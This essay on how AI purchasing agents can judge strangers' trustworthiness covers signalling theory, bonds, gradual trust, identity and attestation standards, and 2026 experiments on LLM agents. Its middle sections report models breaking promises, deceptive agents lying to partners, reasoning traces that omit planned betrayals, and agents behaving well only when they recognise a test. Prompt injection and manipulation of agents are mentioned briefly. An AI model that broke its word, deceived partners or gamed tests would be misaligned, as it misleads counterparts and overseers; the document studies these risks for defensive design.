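The bicycle company releases its drawings in stages because it does not know whether the bracket supplier is honest. The supplier's agent can write that it only wants to sell brackets, but so can a swindler's. Economists and political scientists have worked out when to believe such a statement, and in 2026 several groups tested whether language models keep their promises to one another.

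### When free words carry information

Cheap talk is communication that carries no direct penalty and doesn't bind the speaker. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) argues that ignoring it is a mistake, because the listener's response can still leave the speaker much worse off. In the paper's example, a firm wants to give a demanding job to an able applicant and an easy job to a less able one. If each applicant also prefers the job that suits her, she has no reason to lie and the firm can believe her. If both kinds of applicant want the demanding job because it pays better, the firm learns nothing when one claims to be able.

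An honest supplier and a swindler both want a purchasing agent to think they are friendly. If the agent believed every claim of peaceful intent, every swindler would make one, so the claim should not change the agent's estimate of whether the supplier is friendly.

Many other claims fall between these extremes. In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that a speaker with a limited reason to exaggerate can still be informative if it is vague. Suppose the number of brackets a supplier can make each month is equally likely to be any figure up to 40,000, and the bicycle company wants to order exactly that many. The supplier would like an order 4,000 above its capacity, because it can have some brackets made elsewhere, but a much larger order would leave it paying penalties.

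If the company believed exact figures, every supplier would add 4,000, so exact figures are not credible. The company can still believe suppliers that say only "small" or "large". Suppose it orders 6,000 from a supplier that says "small" and 26,000 from one that says "large". A supplier that can make 12,000 wants an order of 16,000, which is exactly halfway between those orders, so it has no preference between the answers. Suppliers with less capacity prefer to say "small", and those with more prefer to say "large". The average capacities of the two groups are 6,000 and 26,000, which match the company's orders. If suppliers wanted orders 10,000 or more above their capacity, even these two answers would not be credible.

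Farrell and Rabin propose two tests for promises. A promise is self-committing if keeping it is the speaker's best choice once the listener believes it. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. On the marketplace where each agent could report the other for fraud, a promise to hold off is self-committing, since an agent that expects peace gets 4 by holding off and 3 by striking. It is not self-signalling, because an agent that plans to strike also wants to be believed. That agent gets 3 if the other believes the promise and holds off, but only 2 if the other strikes too.

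The game theorist Robert Aumann concluded that nobody should believe such a promise. Farrell and Rabin suspect it helps anyway, because people first take words in their usual meaning and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. That is plausible when two agents each already think the other is probably friendly and only need to agree on a plan, but the promise doesn't help them tell a friendly agent from a hostile one.

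Unverified statements can help an agent judge a stranger's intent when a hostile agent would not want to make them. A supplier's agent might tell a purchasing agent that it can quote a price from the rough dimensions and does not need the drawings yet. An honest supplier loses little by saying this, but a thief would be turning down the drawings it wants to steal. The purchasing agent can therefore learn more from what a stranger asks for than from what it promises, although a patient thief may decline the drawings today and ask for them next month.

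### Paying to be believed

In the 1970s the economist Michael Spence explained how an able applicant can prove her ability when claiming it isn't enough. She can earn a difficult degree, even one that teaches her nothing useful, as long as a less able applicant would find it too much trouble to do the same. Such a costly signal depends on how the effort it takes each type of applicant compares with what that type gains from being believed.

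Suppose that being trusted is worth $4,000 per deal to a friendly supplier. It is worth $5,000 to a hostile one, but only once, because nobody deals with a swindler again. The purchasing agent trusts any stranger that first pays a sunk cost, meaning one it can't recover, such as the cost of making a special sample. The hostile supplier will pay up to $5,000. A friendly supplier that expects only one deal will pay at most $4,000, so any cost high enough to deter the hostile supplier also deters the friendly one. If the friendly supplier expects three deals, trust is worth $12,000 to it, and any cost between $5,000 and $12,000 deters only the hostile supplier.

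The signal works because the honest supplier expects repeat business, so it is no use for one-off purchases, where the buyer needs it most. Even when it works, it wastes money, because a supplier that pays 6 to win three deals worth 12 in total keeps only half their value.

The range also shrinks if a swindler can show the same signal to several victims. An impressive website costs the same whether one company sees it or a thousand do. If a swindler can use it to cheat three companies, trust is worth 15 to the swindler, and a supplier that hopes to win one lasting customer can't afford to spend more than that. A sample made to the bicycle company's own dimensions is better evidence, because no other company wants it. Language models have also made some signals worthless. A long, well-researched letter used to show that somebody had spent days on it, but an agent can now write a thousand overnight.

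### Bonds and risks

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways state leaders can make their words credible. They can sink costs, for example by mobilising troops, which is expensive whatever happens next. Or they can tie their hands by creating a penalty they suffer only if they fail to follow through, such as the anger of their own voters. In Fearon's model, leaders do not bluff with either kind of signal in equilibrium.

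An AI agent has no voters, but its principal can post a bond, which the principal forfeits if the agent cheats. In the example, any bond above 5 distinguishes the honest supplier from the swindler, provided that a neutral third party holds it and detects all cheating. The swindler would lose more than it gained by cheating, while the honest supplier would get its money back. The bond therefore works for a single deal, although no sunk cost did.

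The bond must be larger if some cheating goes unnoticed. If the third party catches a swindler half the time, a bond of 10 costs the swindler 5 on average, so only a bond above 10 deters it. If the third party catches one swindler in ten, the bond must exceed 50. Large bonds can also deter honest suppliers, because the third party sometimes takes a bond by mistake. If a deal is worth 4 and the bond is 10, an honest supplier stays away when it thinks the chance of wrongly losing the bond is above 40%. With a bond of 50, that threshold falls to 8%.

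*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2021) adds installment costs, which a sender keeps paying over time, and reducible costs, which it pays at the start but can partly recover later. As an example of a reducible cost, suppose the tooling for a new bracket costs 6, and a supplier that fills the order recovers 3 of that by using it. An honest supplier would spend a net 3 to gain 4 from one deal, while a swindler that never makes a bracket would lose all 6 to steal 5.

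Two agents can reassure each other without a third party by taking risks. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, finds that this works in equilibrium if trustworthy parties will risk more than untrustworthy ones to reach mutual cooperation. Suppose the supplier ships its first brackets before the bicycle company pays. If the company is dishonest, the supplier loses *x*. If the company is honest, the supplier wins its trust, which is worth 12 over three deals to a friendly supplier and 5 to a hostile one. When the supplier thinks the company has a 50% chance of being honest, a friendly supplier takes the risk if *x* is below 12, but a hostile one takes it only if *x* is below 5. When that chance is 80%, the limits rise to 48 and 20. A buyer with a good reputation therefore learns little when a supplier takes a small risk, because a hostile supplier would take it too.

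In *Signaling under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) ran laboratory experiments with people to test Kydd's model of whether two peaceful parties can find a signal that convinces the other side without putting the sender in too much danger. They found strong support for the direction of the effects the model predicts.

A deliberate message to extraterrestrials (METI) might be weak evidence of peaceful intent, because it reveals the sender's position, a risk that a hunter in Liu Cixin's dark forest would avoid. The inference fails if the sender is so strong that it fears nobody. It also fails for most AI agents, because a swindler who reveals an email address can replace it the same day.

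Language models may also overlook a costly signal. *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (Cross, Haber and Yamins, 2025) repeated a well-known trust experiment with GPT-4o agents. One agent watched a player keep $10 instead of sharing it, and could pay $2 to cut that player's winnings by $6. Another agent then decided how much money to entrust to the watcher. People trust watchers who paid to punish, but the GPT-4o agents at first sent about the same amount whether or not the watcher had punished. They sent punishers 22% more only after a prompt made them consider what kind of person their partner was.

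The signal also failed at first, because every watcher paid to punish until Cross and colleagues gave the agents different personalities, so the payment did not distinguish any of them. A purchasing agent's test could fail in the same way if the strangers' agents run on the same model and all respond alike. The bicycle company should therefore tell its agent to ask what a swindler would have had to give up to send the same signal, and should choose tests that depend on the principal's money or factory rather than on how the model behaves.

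### Starting small and raising the stakes

Companies often try out a new supplier with a small order. If the supplier cheats on an order a tenth of the normal size, it gains 0.5 instead of 5, and the company loses little in finding out that it is dishonest. But a small order won't expose a swindler who fills it honestly so that it can cheat on a large one later.

Farrell and Rabin describe a similar case, in which one of two competing firms offers, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine," and each threatens to end the arrangement if the other breaks it. A firm that plans to cheat at once still wants its rival to accept, so the rival learns nothing about its plans from the offer. Farrell and Rabin add that the offer would be self-signalling if the punishment left a cheat sufficiently worse off than if the two had never cooperated. Forfeiting a bond does this, but losing a customer does not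 hurt a swindler who never meant to keep that customer.

How quickly the company can increase its orders depends on how patient the swindler is. Suppose the swindler earns nothing from honest deals and thinks each further deal has an 80% chance of taking place. If the next order is 20% larger, waiting to cheat on it is worth 0.8 × 1.2, or 0.96 times as much as cheating now, so the swindler cheats now. If the next order is twice as large, waiting is worth 1.6 times as much, so the swindler waits. The swindler therefore cheats while orders are still small only if each order is less than 25% larger than the one before. Starting from a tenth of the normal size, the company would need at least eleven such increases to reach a full order.

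A software swindler can wait far longer than that, because it costs little to run and can keep hundreds of small deals going at once. If it sees a 98% chance of another deal, the orders can grow by only about 2% at a time, and reaching full size takes 117 increases. A swindler that earns a small profit on the honest deals has even more reason to wait.

A clean record from small deals is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose the company thinks an unfamiliar supplier has a 0.8 probability of being friendly, and that half of all swindlers cheat on the first small order while the rest wait for a larger one. One honest delivery raises the probability to about 0.89. Nine more honest deliveries of small orders don't change it, because friendly suppliers and the remaining swindlers would both make them.

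Small orders are still worth placing, because they limit losses and reveal suppliers that are honest but incompetent. But the company should increase the order size only if the stranger has enough to lose by cheating on the larger order. If the third party detects all cheating, a bond slightly above 2 is enough for an order 40% of the normal size, but a full order needs a bond above 5, even after a year of good behaviour.

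### Do language models keep their promises?

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in April 2026 on six games, each played only once. In one game, five diners split a restaurant bill equally. If everyone orders the cheap dish, each gains 3. If one diner switches to the expensive dish, that diner gains 6.8 and the other four gain 1.8 each. If everyone switches, each gains 2. Before ordering, a model read which dish it and the others had publicly announced.

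Across all six games, the models broke their promises in 56.6% of scenarios. The rate was 29.4% for the small model Qwen3-30B, 56.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 63.9% for GPT-5 and 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. When a model could benefit from breaking a promise without harming the group, it did so 72.9% of the time, compared with 38.4% when it could benefit only at the group's expense.

Shi and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 read the reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises. In most cases, it found no acknowledgment that the model making the decision was breaking its word. The researchers conclude that models break promises mainly because they pursue payoff without reflection, rather than because they intend to deceive. The evidence for this is weak, because the prompt asked only for "brief reasoning", and a model can leave out something it has taken into account. Either way, a company that searches its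 agent's reasoning for plans to deceive will miss many broken promises.

Shi and colleagues assigned the promises, so the 56.6% figure doesn't measure how often agents lie when they speak for themselves. They tested every possible combination of announcements, including foolish ones. In one game, everyone suffers a large loss unless someone volunteers. If a model was assigned the announcement that it would not volunteer, in a group where nobody else would either, it counted as breaking its promise if it stepped forward. The instructions also told each model to maximise its payout, and no partner could respond to a broken promise. Shi and colleagues expect that models which break assigned promises would also break their own, but an agent that writes its own promise can choose one it intends to keep.

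In a July 2026 follow-up, *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues let the models write their own promises. Groups of five agents played the same games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent planned privately, announced an action and then acted. How often a model broke its promises depended heavily on the game. Claude Opus 4.6 kept every promise in a game that rewards joint effort but broke 61.9% in the volunteering game. Llama 4 Maverick broke 10.2% when fishing in a shared lake and 98.6% when deciding whether to go to a bar that might be crowded. Where agents broke promises most often, their private plans had usually already described the break.

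A broken promise was not always a hostile act. In the restaurant game, groups of Llama agents announced the expensive dish in almost every round and then ordered the cheap one, which gave the group nearly its best possible result.

Mixed groups did worse. A single Llama agent among four Claude agents gained 0.02 per round, while the Claude agents gained 2.62 each. When the Claude agents announced that they would order the cheap dish, Llama ordered it, but they then ordered the expensive one. The gap appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten. It was slightly wider when Llama announced last, after hearing everyone else, so more information did not help an agent that believed what it heard. In a first encounter, the purchasing agent cannot know whether a stranger's model treats an announcement as a commitment or as a bargaining move.

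Claude and GPT-5.2 agents learned to be truthful but not to cooperate. At first they said they would order the cheap dish, then ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round they said truthfully that they would order the expensive dish. Their ratings of each other's trustworthiness rose from about 1.3 to 4.0 out of 5, but their payoffs never changed. The purchasing agent should therefore record separately whether a stranger keeps its word and whether dealing with it is worthwhile.

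### Free messages that steadied play

Other experiments from 2026 seem to show that cheap talk makes agents more dependable. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (Lore and Heydari, 2026) had small open models play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, in which both players do well if both cooperate but each does better by defecting. When the agents could exchange one free-form sentence before each round, their average cooperation rate changed more smoothly from round to round in most settings.

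*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) extended this to four games. Agents changed their action from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. Most of this effect came from two models, Qwen and Granite, which switched back and forth in more than 90% of rounds without messages. For the other two models, the rate fell by only 14.5 and 8.3 percentage points.

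| | Who chose the message | Rounds | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, April | The researchers | 1 | Share of promises broken | 56.6% |
| Shi and colleagues, July | The models | 10 | Share of promises broken | 0% to 98.6%, depending on model and game |
| Lore and Heydari | The models | 10 | How smoothly average cooperation changed | Smoother in most settings |
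| Lorè and colleagues | The models | 10 | Share of rounds in which an agent changed its action | Fell from 63.8% to 18.9% |

The findings are compatible because the studies measure different things. An agent that promises peace and strikes in every round breaks all its promises, yet Lorè and colleagues would score it as perfectly stable. The incentives also differ. Nobody can punish a lie in a game played once, but a partner can do so over ten rounds by refusing to cooperate again. One of the games Lorè and colleagues used also rewards cooperation whatever the other side does, so honest agents in that game had no reason to mislead anyone.

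Besides making the agents repeat themselves, free messages raised cooperation and average payoffs in all four games. But this benefit may not carry over to other models. *When Numbers Start Talking* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2026) ran the same four kinds of game with GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5, Mistral Large and DeepSeek-V3. Messages changed the outcome for most models and games, but in no predictable direction, and they tended to reduce cooperation when one agent had instructions to be selfish. The bicycle company can reasonably let its agent talk to strangers to agree on a plan, but it should not expect talking to make a stranger honest.

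### What behaviour reveals

If words are unreliable, the purchasing agent can watch what a stranger does. *Modeling Friends and Foes* (Ortega and Legg, 2018) proposed an early test based on how the other side reacts to one's own behaviour. Its example is a machine with two levers that hides a reward behind one of them each round. A player first chooses levers at random, then becomes predictable by choosing one lever 500 times and then the other 500 times. An indifferent machine rewards the player equally often in both cases. Once the player is predictable, a friendly machine rewards it more often and a hostile one less often.

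In their model, the machine's chance of putting the reward behind a lever is proportional to a starting probability (0.4 for one lever and 0.6 for the other) times *e*^(*βu*), where *u* is the player's probability of choosing that lever. A positive *β* makes the machine friendly and a negative one makes it hostile. The formula gives these average chances of winning:

| Machine | *β* | Player chooses at random | Player is predictable |
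|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Friendly | 1 | 50% | 72% |
| Hostile | −1 | 50% | 28% |
| Very hostile | −2 | 50% | 13% |

A player that always chooses at random cannot tell these machines apart. Likewise, an agent that never gives a stranger any chance to exploit it learns little about the stranger's intentions. The bicycle company could tell the supplier that it will inspect certain deliveries, then quietly inspect a few others. An honest supplier sends equally good brackets whether or not it expects an inspection.

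The method has limits in a first encounter. Ortega and Legg's player had 1,000 rounds, but the purchasing agent may have only five messages. A supplier that raises its price when it learns that the buyer is in a hurry would also look hostile in this model, although it is only bargaining. A swindler that suspects it is being tested can behave well until the test is over.

*Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, November 2026) studied copies of the model Gemma 3 12B that played 30 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Secret instructions made each agent benevolent, neutral or deceptive, and 10% of all actions flipped by accident, so a partner could not be sure that a betrayal was deliberate. Deceptive agents broke 84% of their promises to cooperate, neutral agents broke 1.1%, and benevolent agents broke none. A deceptive agent's messages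 revealed almost nothing about what it would do next.

A program given only the text of the model's private reasoning did no better than chance at telling planned betrayals from accidental ones. A second program, which used the model's internal activity, told them apart perfectly, although the test included only 25 accidental betrayals. The purchasing agent can't use the second method on a stranger because it would need access to the stranger's model while that model is running.

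Behaviour, by contrast, exposed the deceivers quickly. Suppose a stranger is friendly with probability 0.8, and that friendly agents behave like the experiment's neutral agents and hostile agents like its deceptive ones. Counting accidents, a friendly agent appears to break about 11% of its promises and a hostile one about 77%. One broken promise lowers the probability that the stranger is friendly to about 0.36, and a second to about 0.07.

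A kept promise raises the probability from 0.8 to about 0.94, just enough to make full disclosure look best on the bicycle company's payoffs. Full disclosure would be a mistake, because the deceptive agents in the experiment didn't try to build a good record first. A swindler that knew about this calculation would only have to keep one small promise to get full disclosure. The purchasing agent should therefore lower its trust quickly after a broken promise and raise it slowly after a kept one.

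Lowering trust quickly can also end a good relationship over an accident. In the experiment, messages made neutral agents more forgiving. After both sides had defected, neutral agents returned to cooperation 22% of the time with messages and 9% without them. But deceptive agents also used messages to make excuses. A swindler can apologize without giving anything up, but full compensation takes away what it gained, so the purchasing agent can ask for compensation before it forgives.

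The agent also has to be able to stop dealing with a liar. Tirapongprasert and colleagues ran a second game in which four agents shared a resource that some of them had to maintain, and nobody could shut out an agent that only took from it. One deceptive agent among three benevolent ones gained 3.76 per round when the agents could not exchange messages and 7.13 when they could, because it kept promising to do its share. The benevolent agents' gains fell from 2.14 to 1.38. The bicycle company is therefore safer buying directly from an unfamiliar supplier, because it can cancel the next order, than joining a purchasing pool whose members it cannot exclude.

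## What can an agent prove about itself to a stranger?

The purchasing agent learns whether a stranger is honest mainly by watching it over several deals. Before the first deal, it can check some other facts using evidence from the supplier's agent that a swindler would struggle to forge. A signed description of the agent is the easiest evidence to produce. Proof that a company sent the agent, a record of past deals and a report on the agent's software are usually harder to fake, and a mathematical proof about a certified document is the hardest.

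### A signed card

Agents from different companies can communicate through Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google launched in 2025. An agent that uses it publishes an agent card, a small file at a standard web address. According to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*, every card must give the agent's name, a description, its skills and the addresses where others can reach it. The publisher writes all of this, so a dishonest publisher can list skills the agent doesn't have.

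The publisher can sign the card. Its software puts the entries into a fixed order with fixed spacing and uses a secret key to compute a signature from the result. The reader arranges the entries the same way, fetches the matching public key and checks the signature, as the Agentic AI Foundation explains. The check fails if anyone has changed an entry. AG2's *Card Signing* warns that without a signature, someone who alters the card in transit can send the reader to a different server or remove a login requirement.

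In version 1.0 of A2A, signing a card is optional, but readers should check any signature they find. A correct signature proves little by itself, because anyone can create a key and sign with it. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, a post on a software vendor's blog, points out that the reader has to decide whose keys to accept. If the purchasing agent takes the key from the manufacturer's own website, it learns that whoever controls the website published the card, but not whether they make brackets.

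### Permission from a principal

The card also doesn't show that the manufacturer gave the agent any authority. A draft posted with the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, notes that A2A has no verifiable way to show how authority passed from a principal to an agent. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) proposes using OAuth for this, the system that lets people give an app access to their calendar without sharing their password.

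The manufacturer's sales manager would sign in and approve what the agent asks to do. A server would then issue a short-lived signed statement called a token. One field ("client_id") identifies the agent, another ("sub") identifies the principal, and others list what the agent may do and who may accept the token. The purchasing agent's harness checks the signature and the expiry time. It also has to trust the server that issued the token, which is simple inside one company but much harder between strangers.

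Under the draft, the language model must never have access to the credentials, so planted text cannot make it reveal them. Bu (2026), in *Review of draft-klrc-aiagent-auth (editor's copy)*, adds that a separate component that handles credentials can enforce its own narrower rules even when prompt injection has manipulated the model. The model can still misuse whatever those rules allow.

A token shows what the agent may do, but not why its principal sent it. Kasselman and colleagues call the agent's task its mission, which a principal usually states in ordinary language. They leave how to translate missions into permissions out of scope. The token could therefore prove that the manufacturer lets its agent discuss brackets, even if the agent's instructions are to collect other companies' drawings.

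*Trust Me, I'm Your Agent* compares agents to Rosencrantz and Guildenstern in *Hamlet*, who faithfully carry a sealed letter without knowing that Hamlet has replaced it with an order for their own deaths. Hamlet seals the forged letter with his father's signet ring. A digital signature would reveal that an order had been changed, but it would not expose a false order signed with a stolen key.

### A record of past deals

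A reputation record collects other companies' reports of how a supplier has treated them. It is the only one of these proofs that concerns conduct, but it covers only the past, and a patient swindler can build a good record. A swindler can also invent customers who praise it, unless each report has to come from a company that has proved its identity.

It is not obvious whose record to look up. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that engineers at a November IETF meeting discussed the difference between software and one running copy of it. Thousands of companies may run the same software with different instructions, so the software's record is little help in judging any one of them. In the bracket example, the record should be the manufacturer's, because the manufacturer writes the instructions and ships the goods.

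An agent can also keep its name when its owner changes. In *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting*, Sine (2026) imagines that a supplier buys the AI agent a company uses to compare suppliers. The supplier keeps the agent's name and software but nudges it to recommend the supplier's own products. Sine proposes the Agent Name Service, a standard that would let anyone check who operates an agent and whether its owner or software has changed. Here, only the ownership check would help, because the software stays the same.

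### Which software is running

Attestation is a signed statement about who or what an agent is, or what software it runs. In the strongest version, a chip in the server computes a fingerprint of the software as it loads. The chip signs the fingerprint together with a random number from the purchasing agent, so that nobody can reuse an old report. The purchasing agent then compares the fingerprint with that of a version it knows. It still has to trust the chip's maker, but it doesn't have to rely on the supplier's word about what is running.

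Kasselman and colleagues place such checks at the moment an agent receives its credentials. The evidence may come from hardware or be the operator's own assertion, and their draft does not require any particular kind. A purchasing agent that sees only the credential may therefore not know which kind of evidence it was based on.

Even good attestation shows only that a certain program was running on a certain machine at a certain time. An honest supplier and a swindler can both run an unmodified copy of the same well-known software. Attestation is more useful if it also covers the agent's standing instructions, but many suppliers would refuse to publish those. If the model runs on its developer's servers, the developer must also attest to it.

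### Proving a single fact

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose an auditor has signed a record of how many brackets the supplier can make each month, and the supplier wants to prove that the figure is at least 40,000 without showing the record. In the classic form, the buyer sends random challenges. A supplier without a suitable record could meet each one only half the time, so its chance of meeting 20 in a row is less than one in a million. Newer methods put the whole proof in one file that the buyer's agent can check without any exchange.

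The proof shows only that the auditor signed a high enough figure, not that the figure is right or that the supplier will use its capacity for this order. CCTI, the research centre whose example resembles the bicycle company's, wants to reduce the risk of a wrong figure with attestations that tie data to their source, such as the records of a production process. It would then combine these attestations into proofs that keep the data confidential. CCTI started with a £2.4 million grant from ARIA, a British government research agency. It hypothesises that such proofs will let agents reach agreements they otherwise could not, but has yet to show that this works in trade.

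### Checking the bracket supplier

Suppose that of 100 strangers who offer the bicycle company brackets, 80 are honest suppliers, 12 are impostors, and 8 are real manufacturers that would misuse the drawings. The purchasing agent asks for each proof in turn. With invented but plausible numbers, and assuming that every honest supplier passes, these strangers remain:

| After the purchasing agent has checked | Honest suppliers | Impostors | Dishonest manufacturers | Probability that the stranger is friendly |
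|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80 | 12 | 8 | 0.80 |
| The signed card | 80 | 12 | 8 | 0.80 |
| Permission from a company in the official register | 80 | 3 | 8 | 0.88 |
| The record of past deals | 80 | 2 | 6 | 0.91 |
| The software | 80 | 2 | 6 | 0.91 |
| Proof of production capacity | 80 | 0 | 6 | 0.93 |

Checking the card eliminates no one, because impostors can sign cards for their own websites. Checking the permission eliminates most impostors, since few control a registered company. The software check eliminates no one, but it shows the purchasing agent which known weaknesses the other agent might have. After the last check, only the six real manufacturers remain, and the purchasing agent has proof of their identity but not of their intent.

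The probability stops just below 0.94, the level at which sending all the drawings at once becomes the best choice, and more proof of identity cannot raise it further. The company can address the remaining doubt with a bond or by releasing the drawings in stages.

### Agents that read each other's code

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described a way to check intentions, at least for simple programs. Each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before it acts. Suppose two agents can each deal honestly or cheat. They get 4 each if both are honest and 1 each if both cheat. If only one cheats, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If neither can read the other's code, each does better by cheating, whatever the other does.

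Now suppose both submit the program "if the other program is identical to this one, be honest; otherwise cheat". Both are honest and get 4. If one player submits a program with different text, the other's program cheats and the player who switched gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching. Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium. It produces cooperation in a single encounter, without a court or any shared history.

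The rule is brittle, because two honest programs that differ by one space would cheat each other. In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed a sturdier version that is honest with a small probability *ε*, and otherwise simulates the other program playing against it and copies what that program does. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other, which simulates the first again, but the chain ends after 1/*ε* steps on average and both are honest. A program that always cheats scores 1 + 4*ε* against this one. If *ε* is 0.05, the cheater scores 1.2, while an honest program scores 4.

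Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* takes the opposite approach. It aims to let agents work together without access to each other's internal state, and version 1.0 still describes them as "potentially opaque". There are good reasons for this.

An agent's code may not reveal what it will do. Its decisions come from a neural network with billions of numbers, and nobody can reliably predict its choices by reading them. Oesterheld's program runs the other agent instead of reading its code, which in principle also works for a neural network. But a language model may choose differently the second time it is run, as models often did in the nuclear benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, or it may behave well only when it recognises a trial run.

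The supplier might also show one version of its agent and run another. Attestation can rule this out, but it can't control what people do, so the manufacturer can still ship bad brackets even if the agent can't cheat. Program equilibrium therefore works better for choices that software carries out itself, such as releasing a payment or a file, than for promises about goods.

Finally, a stranger that can read the purchasing agent's instructions learns its price ceiling and can search for messages that would manipulate the agent, as the attackers in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's experiment did. The two companies could instead load both agents into a sealed machine that releases only the final decision. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* proposes basing trust between agents on secure hardware and programmable cryptography. A sealed machine would hide the price ceiling from the supplier, but it would not stop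 the supplier's agent from manipulating the purchasing agent inside it.

### Standards in late 2026

No agreed standard yet combines these proofs. *Mapping the Agentic AI Protocol Stack* (Edwards, 2026) compared downloads and other public data from November 2026. It found that developers have largely settled on A2A for communication between agents, but there are still many competing schemes for proving identity and delegation. The most downloaded of these, Cloudflare's Web Bot Auth, shows which agent is making a request, but not whom the agent acts for or what it may do.

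In *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?*, Flanagan (2026) found two independent proposals named AAuth. Dick Hardt's version now feeds into work at the OpenID Foundation, while Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White's would extend OAuth. An IETF working group has also adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, which mostly combines existing standards. The group will work on the draft, but adoption doesn't make it a standard.

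Agent identity came up in several sessions at IETF 127 in November 2026. One was about AUDIT, a proposal for common records showing who initiated an agent's action and under which authority. Kühlewind (2026) had requested such a session in May, in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, but the IETF declined in July. The November session was exploratory, and its agenda excluded presentations of proposed solutions. AUDIT records would help the bicycle company find out whom to sue, but its agent could not use them to learn beforehand whether a supplier is honest.

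Many of the people who argue for a standard would profit from it. Sine is an executive at GoDaddy, which sells domain names and contributed to the Agent Name Service, a standard built on those names. Edwards runs two identity companies, though the success of Web Bot Auth hardly helps them. Kasselman and colleagues work for firms that sell identity services, such as Okta, Ping Identity and Amazon's cloud business. *Reflections on AGNTCon + MCPCon Europe 2026* (Caballero, 2026) describes a conference on agent protocols where sponsors supplied most of the content on the main stage. Vendors did not invent the need, since *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) makes a similar case for the American standards agency NIST. But a buyer should be sceptical when a vendor says its own scheme solves the problem.

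The signatures in these schemes also depend on cryptography. In a joint statement in December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI reported weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but did not name the algorithms.

### Who bears the cost

The more an agent proves about itself, the more others can learn about its principal. Another draft posted with the IETF (2026) warns that agent cards show all of an agent's capabilities to everyone, and that showing the same card everywhere lets others track the agent. The draft proposes selective disclosure, in which the issuer signs a scrambled version of each entry and the agent reveals only the entries each reader needs. Others could still track an agent that shows everyone the same signature, so it would need a freshly signed copy of the card for each stranger.

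Private users have more to lose than the bicycle company. In Flanagan's example, someone tells an agent to find a flight that suits a medical condition, stays within a budget and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. No airline needs to know all of that, but services that recognise the same agent could piece it together. Flanagan also points out that an agent can prove its authority without revealing who gave it. For a refundable booking, the airline may only need to know that somebody has authorised the payment.

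Checking past deals puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage. Suppose 20 of the 80 honest suppliers in the table are too new to have a record. The three dishonest strangers that failed the check would then do better to hide their records and pose as newcomers. If they did, 20 of the 23 strangers without a record would be honest, or 87%. That is far above the 25% at which a minimal answer becomes worthwhile, so the purchasing agent should talk to them but not send them the drawings. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick argued in 2001 that some distrust of newcomers is unavoidable when anyone can easily take a new name. They suggested giving each participant a free name that it cannot replace.

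People whose agents carry no credentials may be shut out. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026) advises public services and large companies to check first who runs an arriving agent, then whether the person's permission covers the request, and finally whether the request stays within the service's own limits. An agent without a signature doesn't get in. But Loosemore expects many agents to work through their user's ordinary browser, where a service may be unable to tell them from the user. A service that tried to block them might lock out people who use an agent because a disability makes websites hard to navigate.

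Loosemore proposes limiting the action itself when there is no evidence about the sender, using a spending cap, a fresh confirmation from the person, a receipt and a way to undo the result. The bicycle company can take similar precautions with a small workshop whose agent has no signed card by ordering a few hundred brackets, paying on delivery and withholding the full drawings.
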